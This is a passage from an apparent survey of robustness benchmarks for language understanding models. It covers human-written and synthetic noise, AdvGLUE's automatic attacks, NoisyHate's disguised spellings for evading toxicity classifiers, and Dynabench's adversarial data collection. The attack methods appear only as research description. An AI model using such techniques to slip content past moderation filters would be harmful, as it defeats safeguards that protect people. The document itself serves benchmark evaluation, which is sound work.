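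The small sets also make the scores less precise. BERT's intent accuracy on the ATIS abbreviations was 85.5%. With 99 requests, the standard error formula gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either way. For a score of 97.4% on all 893 requests, the interval is about 1 point either way. The benchmark's scores are therefore least precise for the types of noise that people wrote.

### What the noise did to BERT

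Text in full capitals lowered scores by far the most. On SNIPS, intent accuracy fell to 23.3%, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven intents, and slot F1 fell to 5.0. Sengupta and colleagues used the "cased" version of BERT, which treats capital and small letters as different characters. Its vocabulary lacks most words in full capitals, so it breaks "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", which carry little of the word's meaning. BERT also comes in an "uncased" version that converts all input to lower case, so capitals could not have affected it. The result is therefore better evidence about one choice of model than about dialogue systems in general.

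Intent accuracy on capitalised ATIS requests fell only to 73.1% in the first version. Most ATIS requests are for flights, so a model that defaults to that intent may still be right much of the time.

For the noise that annotators wrote, Sengupta and colleagues report these losses in points, measured against the control sets:

| Noise type | ATIS intents | ATIS slots | SNIPS intents | SNIPS slots |
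|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 19.8 | 2.8 | negligible | negligible |
| Paraphrases | 18.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Abbreviations | 12.3 | 16.5 | 0.7 | 8.9 |
| Morphological variants | at most 1.1 | at most 1.1 | at most 1.1 | at most 1.1 |

The narrow vocabulary of ATIS probably explains the large losses from synonyms and paraphrases. When an annotator replaced "flight" with "plane", the model often changed its answer from the flight intent to the aircraft intent, because ATIS training requests with "plane" ask about types of aircraft. This is a robustness failure for "Show me planes to Denver", which clearly asks for flights, but it may not be one for "which plane leaves at noon", which could ask for a flight or a type of aircraft. Checking whether the labels still held after the replacements would have shown how many of the 225 synonym requests are ambiguous in this way.

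Abbreviations hurt slot labeling more than intent classification, even though annotators had left the slot values unchanged. ATIS abbreviations such as "tix" are specific to travel, while SNIPS abbreviations such as "@" for "at" are common in all kinds of text. Sengupta and colleagues suspect that BERT had seen more of the SNIPS abbreviations during pretraining.

Misspellings also mostly affected slots. Slot F1 on SNIPS fell by 5.1 points, somewhat less than on ATIS. In ATIS, the model had more trouble with "nite" for "night" than with "suntday" for "Sunday". Both versions of the paper report that misspellings changed intent accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but the scores in the first version show a larger drop on ATIS, from 98.8% to 97.3%. Punctuation barely affected intents but lowered slot F1 on ATIS by 8.6 points. In "to Pittsburgh .", for example, the model labelled the full stop as part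 of the city's name.

### Training on synthetic noise

People can write 200 altered requests, but not the thousands that training needs. Sengupta and colleagues therefore used perturbation generators to make training noise:

- For misspellings, a generator substitutes, inserts, deletes or swaps letters in proportions estimated from real errors. Substitutions make up 43% of the errors and swaps only 6%. New letters come from neighbouring keys.
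- For synonyms, it takes candidates from WordNet, and a small language model picks the one that makes the most probable sentence. Morphological variants work the same way, with candidates from an internal database of 120,000 word pairs.
- For paraphrases, a translation system translates each request into Chinese and back.
- For abbreviations, it uses a list of common ones and rules such as dropping vowels ("ppl" for "people").
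- For capitals, it capitalises half of the training words.

For most noise types, the training noise and the test noise come from different sources. This avoids the problem in Belinkov and Bisk's translation study, which drew both from the same list of errors. A higher score on human-written abbreviations is therefore evidence that training on synthetic noise helps with noise that people write. Capitals are the exception, because training and testing use the same rule.

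Sengupta and colleagues tried several noise rates for each type of noise and kept the rate that best balanced performance on the control set and the noisy set. They report results on the same two sets, so the published gains are probably a little too high. Choosing the rates on a separate validation set would have avoided this.

They trained a separate model on each type of noise, then combined the types, which they call aggregate data augmentation. One mixture uses all types in equal proportion. The other, called "best proportion", uses each type at the noise rate that worked best when it was used alone. Training on the "best proportion" mixture took more than four times as long as ordinary training.

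They also tried two additions. Adversarial logit pairing trains the model to give similar outputs for a clean request and its noisy version. Sub-word regularisation splits words into different pieces during training to prepare the model for unfamiliar splits. Neither improved the average on ATIS, where the mixture alone raised intent accuracy by 8.3 points and the mixture with both additions raised it by 7.3. On SNIPS, the differences were 0.1 points or less for intents, and the additions lowered the gain for slots.

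Krone and colleagues had already tried training BERT further on general text with 5% of words misspelled before fine-tuning it on the dialogue task. If this worked, one robust model could serve every task. Slot F1 on misspelled SNIPS requests rose only from 91.2 to 91.9, whereas ordinary noise training raised it to 95.3.

### Where the average gain comes from

The final version's headline result is that aggregate augmentation raised intent accuracy on noisy requests by 10.8 points and slot F1 by 15 points on average. The average gives each noise type the same weight. Here are the SNIPS scores behind it, for BERT without noise training and with the best-proportion mixture:

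| Noise type | Intent accuracy, without | Intent accuracy, with | Slot F1, without | Slot F1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 23.3 | 98.6 | 5.0 | 90.4 |
| Abbreviations | 97.6 | 98.6 | 88.1 | 95.7 |
| Misspellings | 98.7 | 98.9 | 91.2 | 94.6 |
| Morphological variants | 98.0 | 98.7 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Paraphrases | 98.5 | 99.2 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Synonyms | 98.5 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 95.0 |
| Average of control sets | 98.3 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 95.8 |

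The six gains in intent accuracy add up to 78.2 points, and capitals account for 75.3 of them, or about 96%. The paper does not report this share, which is calculated from its published scores. The other five gains average 0.6 points, and each corresponds to fewer than two requests, so they could easily be due to chance. For slot F1, capitals account for about 90% of the total gain. Most of the rest comes from abbreviations and misspellings, and the score for synonyms fell.

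Capitals also largely determine which training method looks best. On SNIPS, training on capitals alone raised intent accuracy by 12.5 points on average, compared with 13.1 for the full mixture. The best-proportion mixture beat the uniform one by 4.0 points of slot F1, 3.9 of which came from capitals.

On ATIS, the gain is spread more evenly across noise types. By the same calculation, capitals supply about 44% of the average intent gain of 8.3 points, synonyms about 26% and paraphrases about 23%. Even without capitals, the mixture gained an average of more than 5 points per noise type. ATIS therefore gives some support to the claim that aggregate augmentation helps with human-written noise. SNIPS gives very little, because BERT already got nearly all of these requests right. An equal-weight average doesn't show this difference. Weighting each type by its frequency in real traffic would give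 a more useful number.

### Training on one type of noise and testing on another

Training a separate model on each type of noise lets researchers test whether robustness to one type carries over to others. Sengupta and colleagues found many cases where it does, and call this cross-noise robustness transfer. If transfer is common, developers don't need to anticipate every kind of noise users might produce.

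Some of the gains from training on one type of noise and testing on another are easy to explain. Misspelled and abbreviated words are both split into unfamiliar sub-word pieces, so training on one type should help with the other. On SNIPS, training on abbreviations raised slot F1 on misspelled requests from 91.2 to 92.7, and training on misspellings raised it on abbreviated requests from 88.1 to 91.3. Training on the matching type helped more, raising slot F1 to 94.9 on misspelled requests and 96.0 on abbreviated ones. Training on back-translated paraphrases also made ATIS models more robust to punctuation, because translation systems often insert it.

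Training on other types of noise did little to help models handle capitalised requests. On SNIPS, these models scored between 19.4% and 29.1% on such requests, close to the untrained baseline's 23.3%.

Training on a different type of noise sometimes worked better than training on the type being tested. For example, the best intent accuracy on ATIS synonyms came from training on paraphrases. Sengupta and colleagues explain that synonyms generated with WordNet and a language model don't match the ones people choose. Coverage also matters for abbreviations. The synthetic training data contained 74% of the annotators' abbreviations for SNIPS but only 40% of those for ATIS, where a performance gap between noisy and clean requests remained after training.

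Training on punctuation raised intent accuracy on ATIS synonyms from 76.8% to 85.6% and on paraphrases from 77.8% to 87.5%. These gains are harder to explain as transfer, because extra commas shouldn't teach a model that "plane" can mean "flight". Perhaps any additional variety in the training data makes the model rely less on single words to predict intent. The baseline may also have been unusually low on these two sets, so that almost any change to the training would look like an improvement. The first version of the paper makes the second explanation more likely, at least for paraphrases.

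The average gains also need checking against the individual scores. For models trained on morphological variants, the published average gain in SNIPS intent accuracy is 2.7 points, but the scores in the same row imply an average loss of about 0.6 points.

### The same baseline with different scores

Both versions report results for BERT without noise training, on test sets of the same sizes and averaged over three random seeds. Most scores barely changed between spring and November, but a few changed a great deal:

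| BERT without noise training | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| ATIS intents, synonyms | 57.6 | 76.8 |
| ATIS intents, paraphrases | 90.9 | 77.8 |
| ATIS intents, abbreviations | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| SNIPS intents, all capitals | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| SNIPS intents, paraphrases | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| SNIPS slots, abbreviations | 85.2 | 88.1 |
| SNIPS slots, morphological variants | 85.2 | 96.5 |

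In the first version, synonyms appear to be much more harmful than paraphrases on ATIS, but in the final version the two are about equally harmful. The final version discusses both results without mentioning that they had changed.

Sampling error is not a plausible explanation. If the test requests stayed the same, there was no new sample. Even if annotators had written entirely new requests, a 19-point difference on 225 requests would be more than four standard errors.

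Three other explanations remain. First, the training runs may have differed. Two models can do equally well on clean requests while relying on single words to different degrees, and the difference would show only on noisy requests. The control scores fit this explanation, since they differ by less than a point between versions for both synonyms and paraphrases. With only three runs, one or two unusual models could shift the average considerably. Second, the researchers may have edited some of the altered requests or corrected their labels. They can't have changed many, because the number of slot values and the average similarity to the original requests are also the same in both versions. Third, they may have changed the training procedure in a way that neither version describes. Results for each run and the model's answers would show which explanation is right.

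The SNIPS score for morphological variants may differ between the first and final versions because of a mistake. In the first version, the slot scores for abbreviations and morphological variants are identical, 95.8 on the control set and 85.2 on the noisy set, which suggests that someone copied one row into the other. Yet Krone and colleagues also describe the errors behind the lower score, 30% of which were slots the model invented. In the final version, they conclude instead that models are quite robust to this type of noise.

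The apparent benefit of noise training depends heavily on the baseline, which changed between versions. In the first version, synonym training raised ATIS intent accuracy from 57.6% to 90.4%, a gain of 32.8 points. In the final version, it raised accuracy from 76.8% to 90.5%, a gain of 13.7 points. The trained models scored almost the same, so the gain shrank only because the baseline improved. On paraphrases, the baseline got worse instead. In the first version it already scored 90.9%, and none of the training tried helped, while in the final version the best-proportion mixture raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.4%. This change also casts doubt on the transfer from punctuation to paraphrases, since the 87.5% accuracy is 9.7 points above the final baseline but 3.4 points below the first.

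Some averages in the text seem to date from before the scores changed. The final version gives average losses of 13.5 points for intents and 18.9 for slots, which exactly match the scores in the first version. The scores in the final version give about 11.9 and 17.1.

Anyone who uses this benchmark to evaluate a new technique should therefore compare accuracy on the noisy test set rather than gains over the baseline, and retrain the baseline with more than three seeds. Research groups that share a test set evaluate on the same noise, but they may still train their baselines differently.

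### RADDLE

*RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark from Microsoft Research, included human-written noise for dialogue systems before Sengupta and colleagues collected theirs. It tests systems on whole conversations. Its main task is dialogue state tracking, in which a system keeps an up-to-date list of everything the user has asked for. The main metric, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns for which the entire list is correct.

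Crowd workers rewrote each user turn in four ways: as a paraphrase, with typos, in more words than necessary and in fewer words. As in the Amazon benchmark, they had to leave the slot values unchanged. Peng and colleagues simulated speech errors by converting the text to audio, adding background noise and running a speech recogniser, which got about 30% of the words wrong, for example turning "postcode" into "postcard".

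These are some of the joint goal accuracies for two models, each trained on only 50 examples per domain. Soloist is a version of GPT-2 with additional training on dialogues.

| | Standard | Paraphrases | Typos | Wordy | Shortened | Speech errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.5 | 31.4 | 22.3 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 31.4 |
| Soloist | 53.2 | 40.3 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

On standard text, Soloist leads by nearly 13 points. With typos, its lead almost disappears, so additional dialogue training seems to have given it little protection against them. A ranking by absolute or relative drop would put GPT-2 first for typos, even though it is still slightly less accurate than Soloist on text that contains them.

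RADDLE's typos also differ from the Amazon benchmark's misspellings. Peng and colleagues define typos as mostly the result of improper abbreviations, and their example includes "plz tell me addr", which would count as an abbreviation under the Amazon scheme. Someone who compared the effect of "typos" in one benchmark with that of "misspellings" in the other would be comparing different types of noise, as well as different tasks and metrics.

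Teams upload their systems' outputs to RADDLE's website, which scores them against answers that the organisers keep private. This prevents differences in scoring scripts from affecting the results, as in the WMT competitions, where the organisers also did the scoring. The Amazon benchmark has no such service.

### Who used the benchmarks afterwards

Evidence that others have reused the Amazon test sets is hard to find. In the copy consulted, the GitHub page for Amazon Science's *Real World Noise Benchmarks for Natural Language Understanding*, last updated about ten months earlier, shows three stars and one fork. The page lists the noisy files but no control sets, so a new user would have to match each altered request to its original to measure a drop in performance.

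Even the same three researchers built new tests for their next project, *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022), which they wrote with two others. They needed noise in several languages, so they collected word changes from Wikipedia's edit history and inserted them into translated versions of ATIS and SNIPS and into two other datasets. Language experts judged whether altered ATIS requests were realistic and, this time, whether the intent and slot labels were still correct. The researchers required 95% of the requests to be realistic and dropped Chinese (86.2%) and Japanese (92.3%), but they kept German at 94.5%.

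Cooper Stickland and colleagues did reuse the aggregate augmentation as a baseline. Applied to English training data only, it raised slot F1 on noisy multilingual ATIS requests from 62.3 to 74.6. Adding their new method, which trains a model to represent a sentence and its edited version similarly, raised the score to 80.7. With both, the score on clean requests also rose, from 71.5 to 84.1, a gain more than two thirds as large as the 18-point gain on noisy requests. They conclude that their method mainly improves the model's general quality. They also call "realistic noise" too abstract a category, since an edit on Wikipedia may replace a correct word with a better one.

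Other researchers continued to build their own tests. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) made another dictionary of errors from Wikipedia's edit history and tested nine models on three tasks, including intent classification. Averaged over datasets and languages, the models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) studied intents and slots under synonyms, paraphrases and oronyms, which are phrases that sound alike but have different meanings. In 2026, Ganesh and colleagues applied their own random changes to 500 voice-assistant requests. They found that removing capitals had no measurable effect on the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text. They did not test text in full capitals, so this result doesn't contradict the one for BERT.

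Later papers made more use of RADDLE's sentences. *PSSAT* (2022) built a slot-labeling test from four of its noise types, and a baseline model's F1 on that test fell from 95.8 on clean requests to 81.5 with speech errors and 87.5 with paraphrases. *Noise-BERT* (2024) used the same test, so its scores can be compared directly with the earlier ones. *DemoNSF* (2023) also used an existing evaluation set, based on RADDLE and SNIPS.

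RADDLE now exists in several adapted forms. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (2023) built a new dataset with five noise types instead of four, on the grounds that no evaluation data with natural noise existed for slot labeling, although the Amazon benchmark had been public for two years. Most of the Amazon benchmark's noise was elicited rather than naturally occurring, but the same is true of RADDLE's. *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (2023) used only 30 RADDLE requests per noise type. If a model gets 80% of 30 requests right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points in each direction. For mixed noise, the paper altered SNIPS with a perturbation generator, although human-written noise for SNIPS was available.

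## Fixed test sets checked by people: AdvGLUE and NoisyHate

Some noise types in the Amazon benchmark have only about 100 requests because annotators had to write every alteration. AdvGLUE and NoisyHate instead used programs to alter the texts and people to decide which ones were good enough to keep.

### How AdvGLUE came about

GLUE is a 2018 collection of tests for English language understanding. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made harder versions of five GLUE tasks: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), QQP (duplicate questions) and three inference tasks. In MNLI and RTE, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. They left out GLUE's test of grammatical acceptability because no well-defined automatic attack existed for it.

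They built the set as follows:

1. They took clean examples from GLUE's development sets, using 1,000 from each of the larger tasks.
2. They ran eight automatic attacks against three models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
3. They kept an altered example only if it fooled all three models. They also dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, and kept the rewritten sentences that were most similar to their originals.
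4. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the set if at least four of them agreed and their answer matched the original label. To qualify, workers had to get 85% of 20 training examples right.
5. They added distractions and ready-made difficult examples from other test sets, without checking these again.

The resulting test set has 4,978 examples:

| Kind of example | Source | Number | Checked in step 4 |
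|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | TextBugger, which misspells the words that matter most to the model | 933 | yes |
| Replaced words | TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO | 1,251 | yes |
| Mixed word-level changes | CompAttack | 362 | yes |
| Rewritten sentences | SCPN, T3 and AdvFever | 672 | yes |
| Distractions | random web addresses, or additions such as "and true is true" | 1,013 | no |
| Difficult examples | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI and AdvSQuAD | 747 | no |

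About 35% of the test set therefore did not go through the human check. Wang and colleagues considered the distractions valid by definition and relied on earlier checks for the rest of these examples.

### How much people rejected

The AdvGLUE abstract states that around 90% of the attack examples changed the meaning or misled annotators. This overstates the share that people rejected, because it includes examples removed by automatic filters. Those filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to fool all three models or for changing too many words. Annotators disagreed on 30% to 40% of the remaining examples, and the majority chose a different label for another 20% to 30%, so people rejected roughly half to 70% of what they saw. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid, so the 90% also reflects how poorly attacks transfer between models.

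After filtering, no attack had a success rate above 11%. TextFooler's rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% on film reviews and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MNLI. TextBugger's typos passed the filter more often, and annotators agreed more about their labels. Its rate on MNLI fell from 69.4% to 8.9%.

### The scores of 2021

These are average scores for the large versions of six models, which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on the ordinary GLUE training data. The last three columns cover parts of AdvGLUE.

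| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Typos | Distractions | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 41.9 | 16.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 42.2 | 17.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.6 | 49.1 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 74.9 | 47.2 | 22.8 |

BERT did worse than random guessing on all five AdvGLUE tasks. The attack examples were chosen because they had fooled a BERT model and two RoBERTa systems. Wang and colleagues tested newly trained copies of these models, which presumably shared many of the same weaknesses. The selection therefore puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in it. However, low scores weren't limited to the attacked models, since ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa.

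The GLUE score comes from a full test set and the AdvGLUE score from examples chosen for their difficulty, so the difference between the first two columns is not a robustness drop in the sense used so far. The ANLI examples have no clean version, because people wrote them from scratch to fool a model. AdvGLUE's creators later published the originals of the altered examples, which makes a proper control set possible for those.

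DeBERTa's lead over ALBERT also depends on the mix of tasks. ALBERT was 9 points better on film reviews, and DeBERTa was 6 points better on RTE, which has only 304 examples but counts as much as any other task. Training methods meant to improve robustness had mixed results. SMART, for example, raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3.

### Whether AdvGLUE still separates models

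The official AdvGLUE leaderboard has no entry after July 2022, when a system from the Chinese research institute CASIA took first place with 65.5. More recent scores are scattered. Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists six from February 2026. Three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 74.9 and 76.7, and three of Llama 3.1-8B scored between 44.7 and 50.3. The test clearly separates the two models, but the training methods used on Qwen differ by less than two points. These scores should be treated with caution because the page gives few details of how the models were trained and scored, and the best Llama result only equals RoBERTa's from 2021.

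AdvGLUE scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the set can still rank them. Some indirect evidence comes from ANLI, the source of many of AdvGLUE's hardest examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on all three rounds of ANLI and got averages from 51.4% for OLMo 3 7B to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, so at least those examples still separate models.

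The same experiments show why new AdvGLUE scores would be hard to compare with the old ones. On clean MNLI, Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% when given only an instruction, while RoBERTa-base, a far smaller and older model, scored 87.8% after being fine-tuned on MNLI. Fine-tuning probably teaches a model how MNLI's labels separate "follows" from "neither", so a prompted model could score lower on AdvGLUE without being worse at handling altered text.

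*Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests language models on AdvGLUE++, which has a confusingly similar name to AdvGLUE but contains different attack examples, and uses only three of the five tasks. Its results therefore can't be compared with AdvGLUE scores.

### NoisyHate: real spellings in borrowed sentences

Some people misspell words on purpose to get insults past content moderation systems. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built the *NoisyHate* test set from spellings that people had used on social media for this and other reasons.

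NoisyHate started with Jigsaw, a collection of about 2 million public comments with toxicity ratings. It removed links, numbers and special characters, along with every sentence that contained a non-standard English word, which left about 132,000 texts. Removing those sentences also discarded comments whose writers had disguised a word themselves, which would have been natural examples of the noise NoisyHate studies.

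Ye and colleagues then used a BERT model trained on Jigsaw to choose which word to alter. They ranked the words by how much deleting each one changed the model's prediction, as TextFooler does, and altered only the top-ranked word. They took the new spelling from ANTHRO, an algorithm that groups words from social media by sound and by similar-looking characters. The spellings include repeated or missing letters, symbols in place of letters and unusual capitals. Some of these types are much more common than others in ANTHRO's results, so Ye and colleagues favoured the rarer ones to get more variety. The proportions in NoisyHate therefore don't show how common each type is online.

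ANTHRO sometimes treats two ordinary words that sound alike as spellings of each other, so the results needed checking. Five crowd workers compared each altered sentence with its original. They had to click on the altered word and then rate, from 1 to 5, how well it could replace the original word.

| Stage | Sentences left |
|---|---|
| After the program altered them | 2,120 |
| After removing those where workers didn't find the altered word | 1,707 |
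| After removing those with poor ratings | 1,339 |

The first filter was meant to catch careless workers, but it may also have removed the least noticeable alterations. The altered sentences keep the toxicity labels of the original comments, on the assumption that a comment stays toxic if readers still recognise the word. The workers didn't rate the toxicity of the altered sentences.

In this report's terms, these are harvested errors. People used these spellings, but a program chose the comment, the word and the spelling, so their combination is artificial. Someone trying to avoid a filter might disguise three words in one comment, or change the word a human moderator would notice first instead of the one that most affects BERT's output.

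Ye and colleagues tested several classifiers, including the Perspective API, a commercial service from Jigsaw and Google that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They counted a comment as detected if its score was above 0.5. On the clean comments, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets detected the most (91.5%) and Perspective the fewest (81.4%). On the altered comments, Perspective detected the most (67.2%), followed by BERT (55.7%). The RoBERTa model thus lost at least 35.8 points, while Perspective lost 14.2. A developer who chose the classifier with the best clean score would have picked one that missed more of the altered comments than Perspective did.

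These numbers are limited as a guide to moderation in two ways. Every comment in the set is toxic, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%, and the test can't measure how many harmless comments with odd spellings a system would remove. A score of 0.5 also doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in different systems, so Ye and colleagues also plotted detection rates across the whole range of thresholds. Perspective was the most robust overall.

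One defence is to correct the spelling first. The best of four spell checkers restored about 76% of the altered words, and the worst restored 58%.

Unlike AdvGLUE, NoisyHate did not require the altered text to fool a model. BERT influenced which word was changed, but the set could include sentences that BERT still classified correctly. NoisyHate scores are therefore closer to the average effect of disguising a word, while AdvGLUE scores are closer to a worst case.

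### How fixed sets age

The main objection to both test sets is that they were built around models that are now old. An alteration that caused errors in BERT may be harmless to a model that splits words differently or was trained on far more informal text. Such a test can therefore make a new model look robust when it only lacks the specific weaknesses of older models.

In the NoisyHate paper, Ye and colleagues retested four altered comments from earlier papers on attacking Perspective. The alterations had originally lowered the toxicity scores to between 0.07 and 0.27, but the same texts scored between 0.55 and 0.88 in 2022. Perspective still missed a third of the comments in NoisyHate, although these four alone would suggest that it had solved the problem. A published score for an online service also needs a date, because the provider can change the model behind it at any time.

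A test also loses its value when the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top models can't be told apart statistically and are close to the highest score that seems achievable. By their measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones did so more often. The exact count depends on how they treat test size. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replace the number of test examples with its square root, which makes the error bars much wider. A set with AdvGLUE's 4,978 examples would count as having 71. On AdvGLUE's leaderboard, the first and fifth systems are 8.6 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 1 point with 4,978 examples and about 8 with 71. Akhtar and colleagues found that using the full number moved most benchmarks into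 a different category of saturation, although the benchmarks' order stayed much the same.

They also found that keeping the test data private made little difference to how quickly a benchmark saturated, while curation by experts helped. The evidence on privacy is weak because the comparison included only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones.

### Whether models have seen the answers

AdvGLUE originally kept its test set hidden and scored models itself, then released the set with detailed annotations on 25 January 2024. Any model trained on web data since then may have seen the altered examples and their answers. Models could have seen the clean originals even earlier, because those come from GLUE's public development sets. A model that had memorised a GLUE example might recognise it with one word changed and answer from memory.

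Contamination is easy to suspect and difficult to prove. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it by removing whole classes of words, such as all nouns, from MNLI and ANLI. Since this takes away information that readers need, it isn't a robustness test in the usual sense, but a model that had memorised an example should still get it right. They measured the share of above-chance performance that remained:

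$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{altered}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

where $s$ is a model's accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Without nouns, the models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for memorisation, a natural explanation because MNLI is older and more widely copied than ANLI. They searched an open collection of training text used for an earlier OLMo model and found the opening sentences of 21% of MNLI examples and more than 70% of those in ANLI's first two rounds. Models did not cope better with the examples whose text was in the collection. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions.

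They then produced 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two language models wrote the second sentences, and volunteers checked the labels. About half of the examples imitated MNLI's style, in which a word like "not" or "never" often signals a contradiction, and another group avoided such cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples, so the apparent robustness came from shortcuts that MNLI's annotators had left in the data.

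This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation for these results, but it doesn't rule out memorisation of AdvGLUE. The search could only find exact copies, and the training data of most commercial models is secret. The evidence also raises a different problem for noisy versions of MNLI. If a typo or synonym leaves the word "never" intact, a model can answer correctly without understanding the altered part of the sentence.

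Writing new examples avoids contamination, but the new items are too easy to rank models by ordinary accuracy. The models scored between 93% and 100% on the clean versions.

### Dynabench: new examples for every new model

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, propose to keep tests difficult by continually adding new examples. Dynabench is a web platform on which people try to write examples that fool a current model but would not fool another person. They see the model's response immediately, and other people verify the successful attempts. Developers then train a better model on the collected examples, and people try to fool that model in the next round.

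For hate speech, trained analysts completed four rounds against RoBERTa models. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected so far. The models made fewer mistakes as the rounds went on, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. The ANLI examples came from the same kind of process, with the first round targeting BERT and the next two targeting groups of RoBERTa models.

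The method addresses the ageing of examples, and new examples can't already be in a model's training data. But scores from different rounds aren't comparable. Suppose one paper reports 70% on round 2 and another 60% on round 4. The second model may be worse, or it may have been tested on harder examples. The error rate during collection can't show which is true, because it also depends on how skilled and persistent the writers are. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates between tasks, because the models and interfaces differ. Models also change from round to round.

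Kiela and colleagues answer that researchers already accept that BLEU scores from different years of the WMT competitions can't be compared. But teams in the same WMT year can be compared with one another, while two papers written a year apart can't be unless someone runs the older model again. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing on all rounds as well as on good fixed sets, perhaps giving the newer rounds more weight. They also want developers to upload their models so that the platform can score old ones on new data. Results would then be comparable for as long as the old models remain available.

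The examples are also expensive. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MNLI and $0.50 for SNLI. The cost is likely to rise as models improve, because writers need more attempts to fool them. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified error. Kiela and colleagues argue that the extra cost could be worthwhile if the examples stay useful for longer.

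Writers may also concentrate on the quirks of one model and produce examples that are unnatural or irrelevant to other models. Kiela and colleagues suggest targeting several different models and adding ordinary text to the test, but acknowledge that they can't guarantee anything about models that don't exist yet.

Dynabench also lacks a control set, which is a problem for measuring robustness. Its writers mostly produce new texts or rewrite existing ones freely. In about half of the entries in the later hate speech rounds, they made small edits to an existing text, but these edits deliberately changed the correct answer, so the originals can't serve as controls.

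## Typing errors in prompts to large language models: conflicting results

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned one task from thousands of labelled examples. A large language model instead responds to a prompt, a request typed in ordinary language, without further training. If typing errors no longer impaired these models' answers, noisy test sets would matter much less.

Two papers from 2026 give developers nearly opposite advice. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* argues that models become robust once they master a task, so researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness. Ganesh and colleagues, who tested 41 open models, conclude that accuracy on clean text doesn't predict how well a model handles typos. Their main example is Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the highest accuracy on clean text but lost about nine times as much accuracy to typos as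 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Whether the two papers contradict each other

The papers define and test robustness in different ways:

| | Study of task mastery | Study of 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Robust means | same answer in all 24 versions of a prompt | small loss of accuracy |
| Alterations | reworded instructions, two or four worked examples, random strings, tabs for spaces, more or less random output | typos, lower case, missing punctuation, swapped words |
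| Tasks | six, from film reviews to graduate-level science | voice-assistant requests with 60 intents (MASSIVE) |
| Models | nine open models with up to 675 billion parameters | 41 open models with up to 9 billion |
| Examples | 100 per task | 500, altered once |

The first paper did not test typing errors. Its main result is that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across all models and tasks. On IMDB film reviews, for example, the models answered 95% to 97% of questions correctly and were consistent on 81% to 94% of them.

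Much of this correlation comes from differences between tasks. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. Within a single task, models with nearly the same accuracy could differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

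This is the same kind of result that Ganesh and colleagues report for the two Qwen models. The findings are therefore compatible, because models can be more consistent on easy tasks while two models that do equally well on one task still differ in robustness. These models also haven't mastered MASSIVE, since the best of them got only 71.8% right. The advice does conflict. A developer choosing between two models for one task needs to know how they differ on that task, and the correlation across tasks provides little information about that.

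The case for robustness as a by-product of mastery also has weaknesses of its own. A model that answers every version of every question correctly is automatically consistent, so consistency has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%. The paper tries to allow for this with a baseline that treats the 24 answers to a question as independent. For a model with 97% accuracy, the expected consistency is then

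$$0.97^{24}\approx 0.48$$

A model's answers to different wordings of a question aren't independent, because a question that is hard in one wording is usually hard in another. A model that always failed on the same 3% of questions would easily beat this baseline without being especially robust.

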